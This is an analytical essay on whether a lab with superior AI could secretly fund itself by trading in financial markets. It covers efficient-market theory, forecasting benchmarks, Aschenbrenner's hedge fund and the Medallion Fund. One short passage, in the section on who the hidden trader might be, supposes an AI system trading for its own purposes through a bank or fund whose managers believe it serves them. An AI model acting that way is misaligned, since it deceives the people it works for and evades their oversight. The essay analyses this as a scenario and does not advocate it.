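# Financial markets as a covert source of revenue for an actor with superior AI

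## The claim that a hidden AI would earn its money by trading

Financial markets, now mostly electronic, are where people buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and contracts based on them. Someone who can predict where a price is heading slightly better than everybody else can make money within days, without building a product or winning customers. Some writers on artificial intelligence have therefore concluded that whoever first builds an AI system much better than its rivals would keep it secret and use it to trade. The profits could pay for still better AI without investors, competitors or governments knowing about it.

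### Two remarks by Ethan Mollick

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the economic effects of AI, made the claim most concisely in a social media post of March 2026. He wrote that the financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". gentic.news quoted the post in *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). Mollick also argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is possible, the first lab to develop a superhuman system "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He added that trading "Beats charging for API access", the paid connection through which customers send work to a company's model.

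The phrase "almost by definition" rests on the argument that forecasting prices is intellectual work, so a system that does intellectual work better than the best people should forecast prices better too. A share's price is roughly the joint opinion of the traders who deal in it, and such a system should find mistakes in that opinion. Selling access to an AI model takes customers, who test it, talk about it and let competitors study its answers, whereas buying a share takes only a seller, who usually never learns who bought it. At its strongest, the claim is that superhuman ability earns very large amounts in the markets at once, and that nobody on the other side of the deal ever sees the AI. The argument is weak at the word "almost", because a price pools what thousands of traders know, and a system can be cleverer than every one of them and still not forecast better than the price.

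People in the industry had joked about something similar for years. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) recalls a 2019 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted that the company had no idea how it would make money. He had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed. Altman did not mention trading, but it is an obvious answer for such a system to give.

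Mollick had made another remark in September 2024 that points the other way. He suggested that traders would be the first to know about such an AI, because their good strategies would stop working. The reasoning is probably that many traders profit from small, repeatable errors in prices. A stronger forecaster who spots the same errors buys whatever is underpriced until the price rises, which removes the other traders' profit. If this happened to many strategies at once, many professionals would start asking why, because their pay depends on the answer.

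So trading, which is supposed to fund the hidden AI, might also expose it. The two remarks are in tension, but both could be true. Traders whose strategies failed could blame bad luck, a crowded market or a clever new rival, since strategies already fail for those reasons. And the lab Mollick describes would keep quiet only as long as it could, which might be a few months. The open question is how much the AI's owner could take out of the markets before someone worked out where the money was going.

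### How a better forecast turns into money

Traders buy and sell by sending orders, which are instructions to trade a certain quantity of an asset, either immediately at the best available price or only at a stated price or better. Orders with a stated price can wait at the exchange, and traders who want to deal immediately trade against them. When many orders are waiting close to the current price, a large purchase barely moves it. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without shifting the price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same asset at slightly different prices and earn the difference. A market maker tends to lose money when it trades with someone who knows something about the price that it doesn't, so these firms have good reason to watch for such traders.

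Traders can also profit from forecasting that a price will fall. In short selling, a trader borrows a share, sells it at, say, $50, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $45, the trader keeps $5 less the fee for the loan. Leverage, which means trading with borrowed money, multiplies both gains and losses. If a fund with $100 million of its own and $400 million of loans earns 2% on the total, it makes $10 million before interest, or 10% of its own money, and it loses the same amount if the total falls by 2%.

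A lab that wanted to trade could set up a trading firm, buy one, or work through an existing one. Hedge funds pool money from rich people and institutions, use short selling and leverage freely, and usually take a share of the profits as part of their fee. A proprietary trading firm trades mainly with its owners' money, so fewer outsiders have a right to know how it is doing.

An edge is any lasting ability to predict prices better than the market does. Alpha is the value of that edge on a particular trade, measured as the expected return, before trading costs, above what is normal for the trade's risk. If similarly risky shares usually return 8% a year and a trader has good grounds to expect 11% from one of them, the alpha is three percentage points.

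The Sharpe ratio measures how steady a fund's returns are. It is the fund's average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what short-term government debt pays), divided by its yearly volatility, the standard deviation of its returns. A fund that averages 12% while government debt pays 4%, with a volatility of 16%, has a ratio of (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. With the same return and a volatility of 4%, the ratio is 2.

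A very strong trading edge is hard to hide because it soon becomes apparent to anyone who can see the accounts. If one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the average annual excess return over T years has a standard error equal to the annual volatility divided by √T, so a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of S will typically show a record S × √T standard errors above zero. Statisticians often take two standard errors as a sign of something more than luck. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach that threshold, while a fund with a ratio of 2 takes one year. Among thousands of funds, a few will do that well in one year by chance, but not many of those will repeat it in a second and third year.

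### Why a lab might hide its progress

Mollick gives profit as the motive for silence. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a longer list of motives. The post uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every domain of interest. The author thinks a secret one is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible" and worries that nobody outside the company would have a say in enormously consequential decisions.

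Some of the motives for secrecy are commercial. A company whose best systems are busy doing research has less reason to sell them to the public, and publicising its success gives competitors a reason to race harder. Other motives concern governments. The home country might want military secrecy, or the company might fear nationalisation by its own government, a shutdown prompted by public alarm, or theft by a hostile state.

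The author also lists reasons why secrecy might fail. Training may need real customers, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, employees talk, and satellites can photograph data centres. The author thinks leaks are less of a danger than they look, because AI systems would do most of the work and few people would need to know the secret.

The last item on that list is money. AI companies raise capital by pointing to users and revenue, which a company with a secret product cannot do. The author considers selling weaker models, finding private investors with strong convictions, or being paid by a government instead. The author mentions quantitative finance (trading by mathematical model) in only one sentence, as an example of an industry where intellectual work earns an exceptional return per person. A lab could give firms in such industries limited access to its models, build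 products for them or compete with them directly. The author does not estimate how much any of this would earn.

The commenters under *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mostly disputed earlier steps in the argument. One doubted that progress would come as a sudden jump, or that its results would suddenly become so valuable. The author replied that progress could look smooth from inside a company but abrupt from outside, if the company kept to its usual release schedule while its systems improved at an accelerating rate. The same commenter expected competition to hold down the value of any extra intelligence, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. That objection is weaker for trading than for ordinary business, because a customer may accept a summary that is nearly as good, but the second trader to notice a mispriced share may find no profit left. Competition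 still matters in trading because rivals with nearly equal AI will already have corrected the easier mistakes in prices.

The commenter also argued that the evidence so far was against secrecy. Labs do withhold some work. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab was holding back research for competitive advantage, including work in which Google's own models did poorly, as Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But withholding a paper is very different from hiding a superhuman system.

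A better test came in November 2026, when Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, described a new model from the AI company Anthropic as "almost" AGI. He judged this by whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Anthropic had launched the model publicly, so by Mollick's assessment, a lab that had come close to AGI chose to sell its model. He also expected OpenAI and Google to release competing models soon, which suggests that a secret lead would not have lasted long. This does not refute his March prediction, which concerned a superhuman system, and he still found important areas where the new model fell well behind people. A public launch also does not show what a company has kept for itself.

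### Whether trading would be the best choice

Even a lab intent on secrecy might prefer another business to trading. In a 2017 story that Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a hidden team inside a technology company that builds an AI called Prometheus and needs money. The team starts with small online tasks, which double its money every eight hours until it is making about $1 million a day and has used up the supply of work. It then considers trying "to make a killing on the stock market" but decides against it, partly because new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have narrowed its options, but mainly because it expects to earn far more from its own products. It chooses animated films and series, and within three months takes in over $100 million a day.

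Tegmark made these figures up, so they are not evidence about real returns, but his comparison is fair. An AI that can beat the market can presumably also write software or design games, and Mollick's claim that trading is "easiest" is a comparison with those alternatives. In Tegmark's story, the media company's success sets off public speculation that a powerful AI is behind it, and the team has to respond with a disinformation campaign, so trading might suit a secretive owner better even if it earned less than films.

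### The argument in five premises

Neither Mollick nor the forum post sets the reasoning out step by step. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Better AI gives an edge. Prices contain errors that a better forecaster can find, and greater intelligence is what finding them takes.
2. The edge earns large sums. The owner can trade in big enough quantities, for long enough, before the act of trading uses up the errors.
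3. Trading does not reveal the AI to other traders, who see the orders and feel the losses.
4. Records and supervisors do not reveal it either, although brokers, exchanges, tax offices and regulators see things that rival traders cannot.
5. The profits speed up AI development, which requires that money is what the lab lacks and that trading supplies enough of it soon enough.

The whole argument is less certain than any one of its premises. A reader who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together a 0.8⁵ chance, or about 33%. The second and third premises are also in tension, as Mollick's remarks are, because with a given edge, larger trades earn more but are easier to detect. A stronger edge eases this tension somewhat, because each trade earns more and the owner needs fewer trades to reach the same total.

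The premises also differ in what happens if they are false. If the first is false, there are no trading profits to hide. If the third or fourth is false, the owner still keeps what the AI earned before someone noticed. If only the fifth is false, the result is one more very rich trading firm, and the race to build AI continues much as before.

### What an owner can hide

"Covert" can mean several things here, and an owner may manage one of them without the others.

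The trading method may be secret. Outsiders knew that the Medallion Fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, existed and made its owners rich, but they did not know how it picked its trades.

A firm might say publicly that it trades by computer but keep secret that its forecasts come from an AI model far more capable than any on sale.

The owner may be secret, as when a fund trades under its own name and nobody in the market knows that an AI lab or a government financed it.

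Finally, the profits themselves may be secret. A private partnership that publishes no accounts can have an excellent year without its competitors learning how much it made.

Mollick's prediction requires only that the AI stay hidden. A lab could run a trading arm openly, report large gains and attribute them to talented staff. This makes the claim easier to defend than it first appears, though people would suspect a hidden AI if a famous AI company had a very profitable trading arm. Hiding the owner and the profits as well would guard against that suspicion, but it would be much harder, because the lab would have to keep the secret from banks and tax authorities as well as rivals.

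### Who the hidden trader might be

Mollick and the forum author both have in mind an AI lab with staff, shareholders and enormous computing bills. Such a company has the clearest use for the money, but it also has many employees who might reveal the trading.

Trading profits would matter less to a state than to a company, because a state can tax and borrow. The forum author expects that the US government could find the capital for a vast AI project if it wanted one. A state might still trade to obtain foreign currency or to spend without asking a legislature. States also have long experience of keeping large projects secret.

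The remaining possibility is an AI system that trades for purposes of its own. Tegmark's fictional team fears this danger most and keeps Prometheus off the internet to prevent it. Such a system would have no salary, tax revenue or shareholders, so it might need trading profits more than a lab or a state would. It could not open a brokerage account in its own name, so it would have to act through a person or a company.

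That person or company need not be an accomplice. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, describes what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents or reliably anticipate what they will do. Outsiders then cannot verify such an agent's aims, and an agent with the wrong aims may look just like one with the right ones. Brunnermeier is writing about agents to which people have delegated financial decisions, and he does not discuss escaped programs. But this kind of covert trading may require only such delegation. The account would belong to a bank or a fund whose managers believed that the system was working for them.

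## Whether better AI gives a trading advantage

### Efficient markets

The main reason to doubt that a better forecaster can beat the market is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that the price of an asset already reflects the available information about it. The economist Eugene Fama gave the theory its standard form in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which describes three versions. In the weak version, nobody can predict future prices from past prices. In the semi-strong version, no public information helps, so an investor who reads every company report and newspaper still earns only the normal return for the risk. In the strong version, private information doesn't help either. Few economists believe this version, because company insiders have repeatedly made money by trading on secrets.

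Competition makes prices efficient. Suppose good news about a company makes its $50 share worth $55. Whoever understands the news first can buy at $50, and as others join in, their buying pushes the price towards $55. After that, the price moves only when there is more news, and since nobody knows what it will be, the movements look almost random. An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have known this from the information they had.

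Competition removes a pricing error only if some trader can recognise it. If spotting the error takes reasoning that no trader can yet do, it stays in the price even when all the relevant facts are public. A superior AI could find such errors and profit from them. Most professional fund managers fail to beat the market, which shows how hard it is for people with similar tools to outdo each other. It is weaker evidence that an AI that reasons better than all of them would also fail.

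### Why some profit has to remain

Prices also could not stay perfectly efficient, because research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could find, nobody would pay for it, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

In their model, an asset will eventually be worth θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, while nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can still try to work out θ from the price, because informed traders push the price up when θ is high. But they can't work it out exactly, because the price also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with value. Some people sell because they need cash, for example, which economists call noise trading. Traders keep switching between paying and not paying until both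 choices leave them equally well off. If some end up paying and others not, this happens when

Var(value | price) / Var(value | θ) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much the traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with the uncertainty of someone who knows θ. If ac is 0.05, the ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.105, so uninformed traders face 10.5% more variance than informed ones. If information is free, the ratio is 1 and the price reveals θ completely.

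When information is costly, informed traders must earn extra returns at the expense of everyone else. For the typical informed trader, these returns only cover the cost of the research. A trader can earn more by learning the same information at lower cost, or by predicting part of an asset's return that the other informed traders all regard as unpredictable, and a superior AI might do both.

The size of the profit, however, depends on the owner's lead over other traders. If AI makes research cheaper for everybody, prices become more accurate and the same skill earns less. The argument also guarantees only enough profit to pay for the research that traders do, which might be far less than an AI lab needs.

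### Four sources of an edge

A trader can be ahead of the market in four ways, and better AI helps with some of them much more than with others.

Some firms profit simply by being fast. When the price of a share-index contract jumps in Chicago, the firms with the quickest connection to the exchanges in New Jersey buy the matching shares there before other traders have changed their prices. Hardware and location decide these races, sometimes by millionths of a second. AI might help engineers design the hardware, but a large language model usually needs at least a sizeable fraction of a second to answer, so its forecast would come too late. A good forecast could be valuable when prices take minutes to adjust. An AI can read a 200-page court ruling in seconds, while a hedge fund's lawyer needs an hour or more, and the price may not settle until people have understood the ruling.

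Mollick's phrase "almost by definition" relies on better inference from public data. Two traders see the same accounts, shipping records and weather reports, and one draws the more accurate conclusion. An AI could compare the footnotes in ten thousand annual reports with what happened to the companies afterwards, and find wording that tends to come before a bad year. This source of advantage improves most directly with intelligence.

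Profiting from secret information takes hardly any intelligence. A mediocre trader who knows about a merger before it is announced will beat a brilliant one who doesn't, although the law often forbids trading on such knowledge. AI labs have many secrets, including unreleased models, chip orders and contracts. Their systems may also handle confidential documents for thousands of customers.

Finally, a trader may know better than others how fast AI is advancing. A lab whose newest system can do most of a software company's work might expect demand for chips and electricity to rise and some software companies to lose their customers. If that system is unreleased, the lab is also using secret information, but an outsider could reach the same view by reading public research carefully.

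Speed gives a firm many thousands of chances to trade each day, and better inference might give it a chance in every asset it follows. A merger tip supports one trade, while a view on AI progress may support dozens that will mostly succeed or fail together.

### Small edges and many bets

The number of bets matters because of a formula that Richard Grinold published in 1989 as *The Fundamental Law of Active Management*:

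information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio, divides a trader's average return above a benchmark, such as a share index, by the volatility of that extra return. Skill here means the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for a useless one.

Suppose a trader bets on whether prices will rise or fall, wins or loses the same amount each time, and is right 50.5% of the time. The correlation between the trader's forecasts and the outcomes is only 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With a million independent bets a year, the trader expects 505,000 wins and 495,000 losses, a surplus of 10,000. Chance typically shifts that surplus by √1,000,000, or 1,000. The information ratio is therefore 10,000 / 1,000 = 10, so a losing year is practically impossible. A trader who makes only 100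 bets a year would have to be right every time to reach the same ratio. People who worked on the Medallion Fund have described an accuracy not far above 50.5%.

Real bets are far from independent. A trader who makes a million bets a year in a few thousand shares bets on the same companies repeatedly, and many of the shares move together when interest rates or oil prices change. The trader can cancel out the effects of known common causes, for example by buying one bank's shares and shorting an equal amount of another's. But unknown common causes remain, and if one AI makes every forecast, it may make the same mistake in many bets at once.

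Even a small correlation between bets can greatly reduce the information ratio. If the results of N bets have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent bets. With a million bets and a correlation of 0.001, that is about 1,000 independent bets, and the information ratio falls from 10 to 0.32. At a correlation of 0.0001, the ratio is about 1. Adding more bets of the same kind hardly helps, because the ratio cannot exceed skill / √ρ. A superior AI might gain more by finding new kinds of error to exploit than by getting slightly better at exploiting the old ones.

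The formula also leaves out trading costs. If a price typically moves 0.5% while the trader holds the asset, predicting the direction correctly 50.5% of the time earns 1% of that move on average, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Many traders pay more than 50 cents to buy and sell that amount.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests come fairly close to measuring skill at drawing inferences from public data. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, entrants can use any public source, and scores depend only on accuracy.

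AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, records that a bot run by the forecasting site Metaculus came 37th in the site's Summer 2025 Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led that summer's Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won the Cup before.

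Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between bots and professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions (*FutureEval Spring Results*). The organisers combine the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the next round by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The bots had lost by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

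The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer ranking, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, a much worse result than that of a team of the ten best bots.

### Matching people and beating a price

A trader makes money only by disagreeing with a price and being right, so an AI that only matches the best human forecasters may still earn nothing.

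Half of the questions in ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Participants see the market's estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then examined whether either group could beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

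The test is slightly unfair because the benchmark scores forecasts against the price on the day they were due, which is more recent than the price participants were given. Dominus therefore also calculated the score for copying the older price, which was 70.9 points. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 did no better. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 points for always answering "50%". With the price they scored 68.1, less than they would have got by copying it.

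The entries that stood out were the superforecasters and Cassi, an AI system that beat the copying score by 5.67 points. Other people had named both as strong forecasters before Dominus tested them, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Cassi's result is the best sign in these data that an AI can improve on a market's estimate, but it doesn't show that Cassi could trade profitably. Manifold, one of the sites that supply the questions, uses play money, and Metaculus has no trading, so the large financial markets are probably harder to beat.

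Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, suspects that some AI systems mostly follow the market. Its *Not So Fast* discusses a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market in forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and argues that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". A forecaster that follows the market can be very accurate without giving a trader any advantage.

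However, these tests would miss the kind of edge that the fundamental law describes. A trader who is right 50.5% of the time needs 40,000 independent bets before the record is two standard errors above chance. No AI entry on ForecastBench had answered more than 3,076 market questions, so an edge worth billions of dollars a year to someone with enough independent bets could go undetected there.

### Live trading and the trouble with backtests

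Contests in which AI systems actually trade have been short. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six leading language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most.

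Those results are very weak evidence about skill, because even a superb trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 would typically have a return only 0.4 standard errors above zero after 17 days. The accounts were also small and used leverage. The losses do suggest that the models did not control their risks well. LiveTradeBench, by Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You (2025), tested 21 models for 50 days on live data from US shares and the prediction market Polymarket. Models that ranked higher in general chatbot rankings did not reliably make better investments. Fifty days is still too short to identify a good trader, and the models in both contests are now about a year old and much weaker than today's best.

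Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports more impressive figures from the founders of forecasting start-ups, who claim to have made large profits on prediction markets and beaten the stock market by 25%. The 25% figure is little evidence of skill without knowing how volatile the returns were and how long the record is.

The usual way to get a longer record is a backtest, in which a researcher applies a strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Backtests of language models are unreliable. If a model trained on text up to the middle of 2026 is asked to pick shares for January 2024, it may choose the chip maker Nvidia because its training data covered what happened to the company that year, and then give reasoning that sounds like a forecast.

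Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of important economic figures, and that instructions to respect a cut-off date did not stop them from using this knowledge. Removing company names didn't reliably help either, because the models could often guess the company from a few details. A safe test has to use events from after the model's training, so the record is again short. A lab could train a special model only on data up to 2015, for example, and test it on the following ten years, but this would be expensive, and the model would lack everything the newest models have learned since.

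### DeepMind's abandoned trading project

DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, has already spent years trying to predict markets. In December 2015, the year after Google bought the lab, a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, visited its co-founder Demis Hassabis to discuss a joint venture. Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said it would first "solve" intelligence and then everything else. Someone who knows about the meeting recalled that talking about markets after that sounded "grubby". The two sides still kept talking and planned DeepTick, a project to apply AI to trading.

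DeepMind later decided to continue without BlackRock. Joe Fenton, a product manager who had studied physics and worked in corporate finance, led more than 20 researchers and engineers. In describing the work, he mentions large quantities of "noisy real-world data" and a product for investment management. The AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but by about the end of the 2010s the effort was failing, and one person familiar with it said it "fizzled out".

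Former employees have given two reasons. Some said that financial markets were too complicated even for AI, while three people said that Hassabis was more interested in other things and never made the project a priority. The second reason fits what is known of him. According to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, he turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18 to study at Cambridge. During the project, DeepMind was also doing the work on protein structures that later won Hassabis a Nobel Prize.

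Both reasons may be true. Trading research often produces strategies that sometimes beat the market in simulation, and most of them fail with real money. It would have been strange to let the project fade away if the team had found a large and steady edge, although Google earned so much from advertising that even a successful trading business might have seemed a distraction. The project predates modern language models, so its failure is only weak evidence about what AI could do now. But it stayed out of the news until November 2025, about ten years after the first meeting with BlackRock, so a famous lab can evidently work on trading for years without the public finding out, at least when the work makes no money.

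### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund tested whether someone who understands AI progress unusually well can profit from it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and argued that the main obstacles would be physical, such as electricity and land for data centres. A few weeks later, he launched a fund of the same name. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) points out that he had no experience managing money. The founders of the payments company Stripe and other technology investors still provided $225 million.

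He bought shares in companies that the AI boom would need, including obvious ones such as makers of memory chips. He also bought shares in Bitcoin miners, mainly because they already had power contracts and buildings that AI companies could use. The fund held just over $200 million of US shares at the end of 2024, $5.5 billion a year later and $13.7 billion in March 2026, according to official filings cited in the Chinese news service 财联社's *AI股神”：再也不碰杠杆了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it returned 439% after fees, according to an investor letter cited in 深潮TechFlow's *先知先死，天才股神的牛市献祭* (2026). Estimates of the fund's size in July range from $24 billion to $45 billion, perhaps because some count investments bought with borrowed money.

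Borrowing had magnified the gains. The fund reportedly owed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out all its own money. In July 2026, investors began to doubt that the vast spending on AI would pay off. The fund's four largest holdings as of March fell by more than 35% in July (Faber, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*).

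The fund had also sold short the shares of software companies such as Adobe, presumably because it expected AI to take their business. Those positions lost money at the same time, because most of the fund's many different bets depended on a single opinion about AI.

On July 24, Aschenbrenner told his investors that this was one of the best times to buy since early 2025 and invited them to add money. Within a week, his banks were demanding more collateral, and his fund was selling shares to raise it, which lowered the share prices further. Other traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Before the market opened on July 30, the fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, at more than 10% below the market price. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026)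 reports that Citadel bought only the part that the fund had financed with loans. The fund kept about $10 billion of investments, including a large stake in Anthropic.

Several of the shares rose as soon as news of the sale came out. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* reported that the Citadel fund gained 5.9%. So Aschenbrenner may have been right on July 24 that the shares were cheap, but his lenders could force him to sell before the price recovered. Professional traders made similar mistakes. The trading firm Jane Street lost about $15 billion that month, partly because it had invested in Aschenbrenner's fund, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿*.

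An investor's result depended heavily on timing. An investment of $100 in the fund at the start of January was worth about $539 at the end of June and, after a 67% loss, about $178 at the end of July. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reported from a letter of November 24 that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, which made the investment worth $188.50. An investment of $100 at the end of June was worth $35 by the same date. Neither September figure includes the further fall in AI shares in October, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes.

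It is hard to tell how much of Aschenbrenner's success was skill, because two years of such extreme returns are too short a record to separate good judgement from luck. His 88.5% gain in nine months is excellent, and he foresaw the demand for memory chips and electricity when many professionals did not. But he made essentially one bet, during a boom in the shares he favoured, and with a lot of borrowed money, though he has since stopped borrowing. Leverage raises volatility along with returns, so it doesn't improve the Sharpe ratio.

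A lab with a hidden superhuman system would know more than Aschenbrenner did, but its knowledge of AI progress would have the same weakness. It might know that chips will be worth far more in two years without knowing what investors will pay for them next month. If it didn't borrow much, it could wait for prices to rise, but its profits would come slowly.

### What nobody can predict

No forecaster can predict everything that moves prices. In the Grossman-Stiglitz model, ε is the part of an asset's value that nobody can learn in advance. For example, a chief executive may die in an accident, or a price may depend on a case that a judge has not yet decided. Weather forecasts lose nearly all their accuracy after about two weeks because tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow too fast, so an AI cannot know the details of next summer's harvest. A trader also has to predict other traders,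 who may be using strong AI themselves and have good reason to be unpredictable. If an AI trades on its forecast, its trades also change the price it was forecasting.

A hidden AI could profit from trading even if price changes are mostly unpredictable. It would not need to know next year's share prices, because a trader who is right 50.5% of the time over a million separate bets can have an information ratio of 10. The unpredictable part of each price change mostly cancels out over that many bets, while the small predictable part adds up. Similarly, a casino earns an average of 2.7% of the money staked on a single-zero roulette wheel without knowing where the ball will land.

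This reply is strong for an AI that finds many small, unrelated pricing errors, and weak for one that has a single great insight about the future. It also holds only if the errors are larger than the cost of trading on them. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI can do this reliably, but anyone who could would have every reason to keep quiet, so this silence is weaker evidence than it would be in most fields. The Medallion fund is better evidence, because it profited from small errors for decades with much weaker computers.

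## The Medallion Fund and what it managed to hide

Jim Simons, whose firm Renaissance Technologies runs the Medallion Fund, worked as a codebreaker before he became a trader. In 1964 he joined the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, where mathematicians helped the US National Security Agency read Soviet messages. Staff could spend half their time on their own projects, and Simons used some of his to look for ways to predict share prices over short periods. He lost the job after publicly contradicting the institute's president about the Vietnam War. He then ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook and left in 1978 to manage money. *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that he first traded on his own judgement of supply and demand, found it gut-wrenching, and turned to mathematicians and fellow codebreakers for help.

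One of them was Leonard Baum, who had helped develop a way of inferring a hidden process from the data it produces. A codebreaker sees scrambled letters and tries to work out the settings of the machine that scrambled them. Baum's models for trading currencies treated prices much like those scrambled letters. James Ax, another mathematician, concluded that the models also worked for commodity futures, contracts to buy or sell goods at a fixed price on a later date. His trading account grew into Medallion, which opened in 1988.

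The fund's results were mixed in its first two years. In 1990 it concentrated on short-term trades and made 56% after fees. It moved into shares later, with Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, whom Simons hired from IBM's research on speech recognition and machine translation. PWL Capital (2020) dates Medallion's take-off to 1995, when they got its share trading to work. Much of this work would now count as machine learning.

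### How the fund makes money

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), for which the Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman interviewed Simons and dozens of current and former employees. Medallion holds thousands of positions at once, betting that some prices will rise and others will fall. It keeps some positions for only seconds and others for a week or two. Mercer reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*).

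The firm searched old prices for sequences that tended to repeat. It expected them to repeat because people react to similar events in similar ways and, in the words of Gregory Zuckerman's book, "Humans are most predictable in times of high stress" (quoted in ferryzhou, 2021, *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*).

Patterns this faint are easy to confuse with mistakes in the data. If someone typed a $50 price as $5, the record shows a 90% crash followed by an instant recovery, and a program that learns from it will buy too readily after crashes. In the 1980s, when many traders kept only daily opening and closing prices, Renaissance was already collecting prices from within the day and correcting the errors in them. By the time Simons died in 2024, the firm was collecting terabytes of data a day, some of it on subjects as remote from finance as sunspots.

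The fund also borrows heavily. Zuckerman told Whyte that "ample and cheap leverage" was an overlooked part of the explanation, and that lenders offered it because the returns were so consistent. His book reports that Medallion could hold about $12.50 of investments for every dollar of its own, and close to $20 when its opportunities looked especially good. At $12.50, and ignoring interest, a 66% annual return on the fund's own money requires only a 5.3% annual return on everything it holds. If it replaced its holdings every two days, it would need to make about 4 cents per $100 each time. High trading costs would wipe out a profit that small, and Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, suspected that Renaissance must be exceptionally good at keeping them down.

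Aschenbrenner's fund collapsed in 2026 with less leverage than Medallion used. Medallion could carry more because it had thousands of bets in both directions, while his bets mostly depended on one opinion. Even so, Medallion lost about a fifth of its value over a few days in August 2007, when many computer-driven funds were selling the same shares, though it finished the year with a large gain.

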